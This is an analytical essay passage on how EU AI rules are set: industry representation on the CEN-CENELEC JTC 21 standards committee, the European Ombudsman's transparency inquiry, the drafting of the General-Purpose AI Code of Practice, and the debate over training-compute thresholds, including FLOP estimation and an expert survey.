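CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own for *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025. Researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others described as taking part, and found a few more through conference profiles. The resulting list had 143 names.

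| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies make up 55% of the 143 committee members identified. But the Commission told the researchers that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so the list is incomplete. If there were exactly 200, and none of the 57 missing people worked for a company or consultancy, the share would fall to 39%. If all of them did, it would rise to 68%. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some kinds of member are more likely than others to mention the committee online. That seems doubtful, because consultants, unlike civil servants, can win clients by advertising their committee work.

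The figures for national committees, which decide how each country votes, are more reliable because they come from membership lists that national standards bodies released. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts the corporate share at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society. The Dutch committee had more members from different branches of Philips than from civil society organisations.

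So industry probably had a majority, or close to one. The count gives less support to the campaigners' stronger claim that a few very large technology companies dominate. The campaigners identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, for a total of at least 15 people, or about a tenth of the list. More than half of the company representatives were European.

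### How two opposite majorities can both be right

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was still the majority on the committee and called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". A year later, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission took this from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025, but it gave no percentages and did not define "independents".

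Membership may have changed between the two counts, but they could differ even if it hadn't. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' list described themselves as independent, 89 of the 143 people, or 62%, would fall outside the company category. The same committee could then have a corporate majority by one count and a non-corporate majority by the other. The disagreement would be about who pays the consultants, which they don't have to declare publicly.

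The Commission can't easily find out who employs the experts either. According to its reply, the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about each other's identity and affiliation. In their own reply, attached to the Commission's, the standards bodies pointed out that every draft goes to a public enquiry and that they had done more than usual to inform outsiders, such as running a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. These measures help people follow the work, but they don't disclose the experts' employers.

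The Commission gave two reasons why a central role for industry is reasonable. The first, an argument from competence, is that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialist knowledge. The second is that companies are the main users of those specifications. This is closer to an argument from stakes, and it applies equally to people rejected by a hiring system that a standard allowed.

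### From seats to influence

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people involved in European AI standards, several of them anonymously. One said they had watched people from seven countries raise their hands to voice very similar opinions, and had later realised that all seven had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company.

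These are anecdotes, and the first has a single unnamed source. But they describe a real problem for a chair who has to judge consensus. Seven experts from seven countries look like broad support, but if one employer instructed them all, they represent only one opinion. A chair who doesn't know where they work can't make the correction that follows from the voting models.

The active group is much smaller than the membership. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, membership figures are a poor guide to who drafts the standards, since two employees of one company could be nearly half of the writers. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, said that a draft often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal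 policy on the subject can submit it and so determine how the draft is framed.

Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations, and the company hosted a plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024. This shows that Microsoft was active and had standing, but it is weak evidence of control. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed on, and the Commission noted that a university hosted the next plenary.

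### The dispute over quality management

One dispute is a better test of influence because both the aim and the result are known. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, that is, documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. ISO and IEC already had an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who worked on both the international committee and the European one, JTC 21, said US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it. Companies that already followed it would have had little to change. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management item.

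Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 dealt with how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act regulates products. The standard also treated risk as a matter for the organisation, which could weigh possible harm to people against opportunity and profit, whereas the Act uses the word to mean risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee agreed to go through the standard line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from it elsewhere. The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement.

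The working group agreed unanimously on its draft on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to publish. A representative of small businesses chaired the group. CEN and CENELEC published the standard as EN 18286 in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

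The companies that reportedly wanted ISO/IEC 42001 adopted failed to get it, despite having many seats and the editor's job. It mattered that the law already defined risk and that someone outside the committee could refuse a standard that used a different definition. The episode counts against the idea that whoever drafts a standard always gets the result they want.

It also caused a delay of more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted delay to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no proof. Companies did gain time, though they could have benefited from the delay without causing it. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the unfinished standards as the reason.

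The handling of the definition of risk also suggests that a committee's membership matters. The expert who sat on both committees said that nobody had challenged the definition at ISO/IEC until JTC 21 examined it. The ISO/IEC participants were reportedly almost all from large technology companies. This would be expected if people from similar employers tend to miss the same problem, but JTC 21 also had a law to check the definition against, and the international committee did not. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts, and six of the seven editors listed for those texts worked for companies. A company could therefore shape a European draft through an international committee that most European civil society groups don't attend.

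### The fast track and the state of the standards

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission then gave them until August 2026. In October 2025 their technical board adopted exceptional measures under which a draft that gets a positive vote at the public enquiry can be published without the final vote. The board also asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of "already active experts" to finish the six most delayed drafts, which the larger working groups would then receive for information and final comments.

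This is a clear case of competence weighting through access, because somebody had to choose whom to trust with the text. The people chosen were already active. They presumably understood the drafts best, but they had also been able to afford years of meetings. The law firm CMS reports that the drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where technical choices and value judgements are hardest to separate. Supporters thought the plan balanced urgency with transparency, while some drafters within the standards bodies said it was likely to seriously harm standardisation. JTC 21's chair wrote an implementation plan that tried to take the objections into account.

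The shortened procedure also makes the public enquiry less useful to outsiders. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to a national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. But if a draft skips the final vote, the committee will address the comments only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A consumer group could point out a serious flaw in a draft on bias, and the draft could still be published unchanged. If the Commission then accepted that version, companies could rely on it until a revision appeared. CEN and CENELEC describe the measures as exceptional and temporary.

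In October 2026 the Commission published a reference to EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard a presumption of conformity. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The rest of the programme is far behind. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg website on standards, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development, and several of the published documents are technical reports, which have no such legal effect.

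### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the committee's secrecy and balance. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* contains her 13 questions to the Commission and her request to inspect a list of members with their affiliations. She noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. She found this hard to reconcile with rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

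The Commission accepted more responsibility in its reply of February 2026. Seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers, who could not vote and took no part in the drafting. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also pointed out that the European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after publication.

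The Commission was less accommodating on transparency. The court ruling that gave the public access to harmonised standards covers texts whose references are in the Official Journal. The Commission considers that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the same public interest doesn't apply to them, and that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. This reading of the ruling is coherent, but it gives the public a right to the text only after the committee has decided what goes into it.

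The complainant wanted rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much-needed expertise. That is a good objection to banning conflicts of interest, but a much weaker one to publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients, which the complainant had also asked for and which would exclude nobody. People often don't discount biased advice enough even when the bias is disclosed, as the experiment with the jar of coins showed, but disclosure would at least let a chair notice that seven of the people raising their hands work for the same company.

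On 30 April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified its role but that important questions about transparency remained. According to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to require more openness from the standards bodies. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act, so the membership may well stay secret.

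### Outsiders draft the code

JTC 21's standards cover high-risk uses of AI, and most of the companies involved don't train frontier models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to the case of the engineer on the compute committee, because the main companies it would bind were frontier developers.

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code, most of them academics. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The 13 led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on assessing, reducing and governing systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models might pose. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions before drafting began. The chairs published drafts in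 November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025.

Model providers also had dedicated workshops with the chairs, which other participants did not. The chairs, who did not work for developers, kept control of the text, although Corporate Europe Observatory had predicted before the final version existed that providers would do the bulk of the work in these workshops. Providers advised on the code, whereas in JTC 21 company staff could sit in the groups that wrote the drafts.

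This is quite close to the jury analogy, in which the engineer testifies and others decide, except that the other side could not cross-examine her. If a developer told the chairs in a workshop that a test wasn't feasible, a university group that ran similar tests would not have been there to disagree. The chairs were experts and could probably spot many bad arguments, but they couldn't check what a company said about its own unpublished models.

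Three provisions show how the text changed, the first of which concerns outside testing. The March 2025 draft required developers, with some exceptions, to have independent assessors examine their most capable models before release. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, called external assessments burdensome. Kent Walker, who oversees Google's public policy work, also criticised third-party testing. The final code still requires outside evaluation unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none.

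Few organisations outside the developers can evaluate frontier models, so a company might often be able to use the second exception by truthfully saying that nobody suitable was available. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the chairs wrote this exception to please companies or because evaluators are scarce.

The second provision concerns which risks a developer must assess. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The final code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Risks to fundamental rights remain in a broader process for identifying other dangers.

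Civil society groups objected to the change, and a shorter mandatory list does suit developers, but that doesn't establish that developers caused it. The AI Act gives another possible explanation. It ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas even a small, simple system can discriminate against job applicants. Drafters might therefore have made the same change without any lobbying.

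The third provision concerns copyright. The March draft expected companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether training data they obtained from others had been collected lawfully. The final code has no separate measure on this. Developers had complained that the copyright rules went beyond existing law, so this looks more like a concession. But three provisions are far too few to measure influence, and they were not picked at random. Of the three, outside testing matters most directly for safety, and it stayed in despite explicit industry opposition.

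### Who signed

Most large American and European developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. Google signed while warning that parts of it might slow AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

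Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the companies had not simply written a code that suited them all. The signatures are harder to interpret. A company might sign because the code requires little beyond what it already does, or because even a demanding code is an easier way to prove compliance than the alternatives. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter is slightly more informative, because a company willing to reject the rest would probably have rejected that chapter too if it had been very burdensome.

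A separate complaint to the Ombudsman concerns the code. In February 2026 Anjinho opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the code and the Commission's guidelines on the Act, including on energy consumption reporting. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, she also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the code general validity across the EU. She closed what appears to be the same inquiry in October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). Such a gap matters because a company that follows the code can say it has done its duty, even where the code requires less than the law.

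### What interviewees agree on

Interview studies can't show how common a practice is. People who are frustrated with a committee may be more willing to talk about it, and Corporate Europe Observatory was looking for evidence of corporate power. Still, its findings on the barriers facing civil society match those of researchers who had other aims. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reported in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that civil society groups found it hard to join standards work because the process was slow, complicated and opaque, and because they lacked money for it. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also mentioned difficulties with participation.

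People with some reason to defend the system say the same, which is more persuasive. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the groups it funds to represent the public still struggle with the length and cost of the process and a shortage of standardisation skills. Its funding averages €1.37 million a year for consumers, €833,000 for the environment and €366,000 for trade unions, and covers standards on every subject, not just AI. One person at a non-profit organisation said it had taken nine months to get access to the documents.

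There is less agreement about whether participation makes a difference once a group has joined. The few civil society experts on JTC 21 said they were making a difference in the working groups. Trade unions lead its task group on inclusiveness, and consumer experts sit in every working group. Dornier accepted that more people were taking part than usual but wanted to see the votes before deciding whether this mattered. Civil society may have done better on AI than on most subjects, as the Commission maintains, and still have too few experts to follow every clause.

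### Whether the Commission should write contested standards itself

Yeung and Shaw argue that politically contested standards belong with the Commission and not with private standards bodies. The AI Act requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but doesn't say how much risk that is. If a standard supplies the answer, a committee of engineers has decided how much discrimination or injury people should tolerate. Nobody elected the committee to make that decision, which would be a problem even if it were perfectly balanced and selfless. The case for giving these standards to the Commission therefore doesn't depend on showing that companies have captured JTC 21.

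A committee can also avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable. The checklist that the Commission uses to review standards includes an instruction to drafters to avoid interpreting legal requirements. If JTC 21 follows this literally and describes only a process for assessing risk, each company will choose its own acceptable level and document how it got there, and nobody with public authority will have made the choice. Shrishak described how a company could complete every step for detecting bias, comply with the standard and still sell a system that harms people.

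The AI Act already allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which have a similar legal effect to harmonised standards, if the standards bodies fail to deliver suitable ones. In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no current plans to do so, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gap and would reconsider if a finished standard proved inadequate.

The opposing case is that standards bodies have skill and speed that governments lack. Mueller and Yoo's defence of private standards is one example. The argument about skill is quite strong. The Commission found that it had enough expertise to review the drafts, but reviewing a test for robustness is easier than inventing one, and a dozen officials can't replace a committee of more than 200. Companies also know which requirements their engineers can carry out, and a standard doesn't protect people if it requires a measurement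 that nobody can make.

The record gives less support to the claim about speed. JTC 21 missed its deadline by so much that the EU postponed parts of the law, while the code's drafters finished their text about ten months after the first plenary meeting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to JTC 21, because the code was voluntary, covered a narrower subject and didn't need dozens of national bodies to agree. But the code shows that a public authority can get a technical text written quickly if it appoints people to write it and accepts that some participants will be unhappy.

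If the work moved to the Commission, developers would still lobby the Commission, as they lobbied over the code. But the Parliament and the public would have somebody to hold responsible for the result.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 suggests a less drastic solution. The law and the Commission settled whose risks counted, and the committee then wrote the procedures. This would have worked better if the Commission had said whose risks counted before the committee spent a year arguing about it. For bias, the Commission could state how large a difference in error rates between groups is tolerable for a given use, or say who should decide, and leave JTC 21 to decide how to measure it. Somebody would still need to check the method for hidden value judgements.

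Roberts and Ziosi propose leaving the newest technical issues to specialised intermediaries, organisations that stand between the regulator and the companies and know enough to test what the companies say. This would divide the work by how settled the subject is. It would suit a question such as how to count the compute that a developer uses to generate training data, where practice changes too fast for a three-year standards project.

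The intermediary would be less suitable for new and politically contested questions, such as how dangerous a model must be before an outside body has to test it. It would know more than the Commission but have no better mandate than JTC 21. Its independence would also depend mainly on who pays it and whether it can examine frontier models without the developers' permission, which the proposal has to settle. If most of its staff came from the developers and expected to go back, it would be much like the small drafting groups that JTC 21 set up in 2025, except that fewer people would be entitled to comment on the result.

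## Compute thresholds: who argued for which line, and what surveyed experts say

Choosing a compute threshold is both a technical and a political decision. The EU chose 10²⁵ FLOP, while American lawmakers have mostly chosen 10²⁶.

### From parameters to FLOP

The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D looks simple, but it is easy to apply wrongly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these figures by six gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or six times the EU threshold. However, V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, because its designers split the network into parts and each token passes through only a few of them. The correct estimate is

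6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is a third of the EU threshold. A committee member who had never met this kind of model would put it on the wrong side of the line.

An engineer can also estimate the total from the hardware by multiplying together the number of chips, their maximum speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, point out that cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing, so a regulator with access to the bills could check a developer's figure. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent technical check of this kind.

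The two estimates should roughly agree if everyone counts the same work, but Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for what to count. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from its main body of data. Under the AI Act, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data also count. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the final run and 2 × 10²⁴ for the rest, its model would exceed the EU threshold only under the Act's method of counting.

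### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Larger training runs reliably reduce a model's prediction errors. They also tend to make it more capable, but much less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Anderljung and colleagues reply that being nearly correct often doesn't matter, since a self-driving car, for example, is judged by how often it crashes.

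Better algorithms weaken the link further. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer in April 2026 could have achieved with 10²⁵ FLOP roughly what took 10²⁶ when President Biden signed his executive order on AI 30 months earlier, in October 2023. The rate comes from past models and may have changed, but even half that rate would matter for a fixed threshold in a law meant to last a decade.

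Developers can also improve a model after its main training through fine-tuning, better prompting and access to tools, which can add as much capability as five to thirty times more training compute. They can also use more compute at inference, when the finished model answers users, by letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training needs only 10²⁴ if the developer uses enough compute at inference. Both the EU and US rules attached duties only to training compute, so a developer who shifted compute to inference could stay below the threshold.

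Adding inference compute to the total would not easily fix the problem, because a model's total inference compute depends largely on how many people use it, and a popular model isn't necessarily dangerous. The compute used for a single answer would be more informative, but developers rarely publish it.

Models trained with less compute than a threshold can still be highly capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, places DeepSeek-V3 near the state of the art in August 2025, although its training compute was well below both thresholds. Specialised models can be dangerous with much less compute. In one experiment, researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within six hours it had proposed tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons.

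Meanwhile compute keeps getting cheaper, so each year developers with less money can reach a fixed threshold. The same threshold can thus end up missing dangerous models while covering small companies. Pistillo and colleagues still consider training compute the best first filter available, partly because an outsider could verify it after training. They want a compute threshold that triggers closer examination and can be updated.

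### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The Commission can also designate models below the line | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ | Compute for training cost over $100 million | Vetoed |
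| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue over $500 million | Enacted |

The executive order required companies to report to the government on models above its threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model above its own threshold is highly capable, and requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Clark (2024) wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a company above either threshold would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his prediction also applied to his own company.

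In 2024, the EU threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. No known model had reached the American threshold, which was about five times GPT-4's training compute. Even in March 2025, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (note reproduced in Willison, 2025). Mollick probably could not have got this information from anyone else.

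Cost and revenue tests protect smaller companies as compute gets cheaper, but they don't address small models that become dangerous. Under a revenue test, a well-funded start-up could also train an enormous model and avoid the heavier duties because it had no sales.

### Who argued for which number

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a level above which a model might have dangerous capabilities. They estimated that this much compute would cost around $100 million or more, and suggested exempting everything below it to avoid burdening small and academic developers. The executive order used the same figure, but officials didn't necessarily take it from the paper, which was being revised in the same months. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the order's threshold arbitrary.

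It is unclear whether the suggestion went against the interests of the developers that employed some of the authors. Large developers would be the first to cross the threshold, so their staff were proposing regulation of their own companies' next models. But the threshold exempted every model then on sale. The paper warned that a licensing system could concentrate power in the companies that got licences, and that rules written with private-sector expertise might favour industry. Under the voting models, a regulator should give extra weight to advice that goes against the adviser's interests, but would not know whether this advice did.

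California's SB 1047 then used the same threshold as the executive order. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, defended the threshold in a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* Wiener argued that developers had already tested the models below 10²⁶ for highly hazardous capabilities, and that current evidence showed many of them could not cause critical harm. This criterion is clear and explains why the threshold was above every model on the market, but it depends on how good those tests were.

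Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, objected to any limit on "how much math you're allowed to do", and asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. His firm invests in start-ups that might one day exceed the threshold. SB 1047 and the executive order called for tests and reports, which a company that can spend $100 million on a training run can probably afford. The cancer example would be a good argument against banning large models, but neither measure was a ban. Horowitz had a stronger argument when he doubted that only a handful of big companies would ever make the most capable models. The executive order's threshold had no cost test, so it would have covered start-ups as compute got cheaper.

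The best-known technical critic was Sara Hooker, who led the non-profit research division of the AI company Cohere. In a July 2024 paper, she called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and found no clear scientific support for using them to measure danger. Hooker is also listed as an author of the 2023 paper that offered 10²⁶ as an example, although according to its notes, authors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

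Her employer's interests aren't enough reason to dismiss her criticism. No publicly available model had reached 10²⁶, so the threshold imposed nothing on the models Cohere had released. Lawmakers might conclude from her argument that smaller models can be dangerous and regulate companies like Cohere sooner, or they might drop thresholds altogether, which would benefit every developer, including Cohere. DeepSeek-V3 has since supported the claim that thresholds miss capable models. That is a good reason to add other ways of identifying them, but a weak reason to stop using compute as a first filter, because capability tests come too late to replace it and have no agreed method.

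Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, told ABC News that the measure was made in good faith but was already becoming obsolete. He wanted higher standards for models with a greater effect on society and less demanding procedures for exploratory ones. Many of the people who share models through Hugging Face would probably welcome that. The proposal is sensible for harms that grow with the number of users, such as discrimination, but works less well for weapons, since one user may be enough to cause the harm.

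Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, agreed that thresholds didn't capture exactly what regulators wanted, but he suspected some opponents of using this to avoid any regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, have a similar suspicion about demands for more evidence. They report that five of the seventeen people who wrote one such appeal had business affiliations it did not disclose, including a senior post at Meta.

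More usefully, Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with a model, from process regulation, which covers things like registration and record-keeping. They accept that a crude measure such as compute may be a poor basis for forbidding a model's release. But they argue that if crossing the line only means registering the model, a mistake means some paperwork for a company, and the government learns something it could not have learned by waiting. This seems right for a single registration, but less clearly so for the AI Act, whose duties go well beyond registration. They also concede that information gathered this way could lead to stricter rules later, but reply that in that case the evidence would have persuaded someone that those rules were needed.

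People's opinions partly followed their interests, but not closely enough to predict what each person would argue. The investor opposed the threshold, and company employees were on both sides. Hardly anyone defended compute as a good measure of danger. People mostly disagreed about whether a poor measure was good enough for the duty attached to the threshold.

### What the surveyed experts said

In autumn 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD's AI policy network asked a larger group about such questions. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is based on answers from 166 of the 379 people invited. Most of those invited were experts in the OECD network, and the rest were other AI researchers. Among respondents who gave their sector, about 26% were academics, 24% worked in the public sector,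 22% in the private sector and 21% in civil society.

Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Their views on who should set thresholds, including those based on capability or risk, were fairly clear:

| Who should set thresholds? | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
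| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Participants agreed second most strongly, out of 98 statements, that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also thought that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44), but still wanted companies to contribute information and opinions (1.12). This resembles an arrangement in which an expert with a stake in the outcome testifies and other people decide.

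They most wanted input from academic and research institutions (1.43) and least wanted it from the general public (0.66). Academics were the largest group in the sample, and everyone was there as an expert, so this preference warrants some of the caution we would apply to a developer's. Some participants argued that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. The citizens' juries on explaining AI decisions suggest that this underestimates what people can do after a few days of briefing.

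Participants mostly agreed that regulators should not use training compute alone to decide that a model's risk is unacceptable (1.20), and they moderately supported using it to pick out models for closer examination (0.68). They were more divided on whether some thresholds should be based on training compute than on any other statement, and the average score was only 0.28. They opposed a single compute threshold (−0.53) and weakly supported having two or more (0.24), though more than a tenth answered "I don't know" to each of these two statements.

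Private-sector participants leaned slightly against using compute to select models for closer examination (−0.17), while the other participants favoured it (0.79). They were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33), and less worried that weak tests make capability thresholds hard to apply (0.67 against 1.46). An outsider could in principle verify compute from hardware records, whereas capability tests depend on access that the developer controls. The answers therefore suggest that people in industry preferred capability thresholds, the measure over which companies have more control.

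But that evidence is weak. The reported averages are consistent with groups as small as 12 and 33 people. Schuett and colleagues picked out the largest differences across 98 statements, and some of those differences would be large by chance. The printed confidence interval for the answers about compute does not contain the reported difference, apparently because of a misprint. Private-sector participants did not necessarily work for frontier developers, and those who did may have disliked compute thresholds because they knew how easily a company could get around them.

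The researchers had also invited public comments through the OECD network's website. They received 45 responses, mostly from people who had seen the announcement there, in an email or on LinkedIn, so the respondents were not a representative sample of the public. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect measure of risk, and 26 wanted it used only alongside other thresholds. Three thought it sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed it. Among other suggestions, 14 people proposed considering how many people a model reaches and where they use it.

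The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and its authors admit that the questions may have implied that they were. Two of the authors, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager, were also listed on the 2023 paper that suggested 10²⁶. Participants gave almost equal, moderate support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), practice in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), so even the experts did not claim that their opinions should settle how much risk is acceptable.

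### Where expertise should decide

The case for deferring to engineers is strongest on measurement. ABC News reported the American threshold as 10²⁶ operations *per second*, mistaking a total for a speed. The executive order also set a speed threshold for computing clusters, of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would need about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A committee without anyone who notices such errors could write a rule that applies to no existing machine. Engineers should also have most of the say on how to count artificial data, or a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time.

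Expertise is also needed for forecasts, such as how fast algorithms will improve or how many models will cross a given line next year. A committee can record these forecasts and score them later. AI specialists have often underestimated progress, so the committee should probably plan for a threshold to go out of date sooner than they predict.

Experts have no special standing on how much risk is tolerable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, four of which would forbid training above a set amount of compute: 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The people behind these proposals presumably all understand the measure, yet their limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Some of that gap must come from different forecasts, but some comes from different aims. Wiener wanted to spare models that developers had already tested. The draft treaty is meant to prevent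 superintelligence and would forbid new training runs as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

Who should bear the burden of monitoring is also a political question. The draft treaty would start monitoring at 10²² FLOP, which sixteen advanced chips can reach in about a week, so it would cover many university groups. An engineer can say how many groups that is and what monitoring would cost them, but people who answer to the public should decide whether those groups should accept it for everyone else's safety.

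Christiano's division of labour, in which the legislature sets the aim and specialists set the number, could take several forms. Anderljung and colleagues suggest one in which rules apply only to models likely to be more capable than any already shown to be safe. They admit this is hard to apply, because a new algorithm can make a smaller model more dangerous than a larger one, and somebody has to judge which changes matter. They also suggest using a formula to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, much as governments adjust money amounts for inflation. Specialists could run the formula, but they would still have to agree on how to measure algorithmic progress, and a developer would gain from a low estimate.

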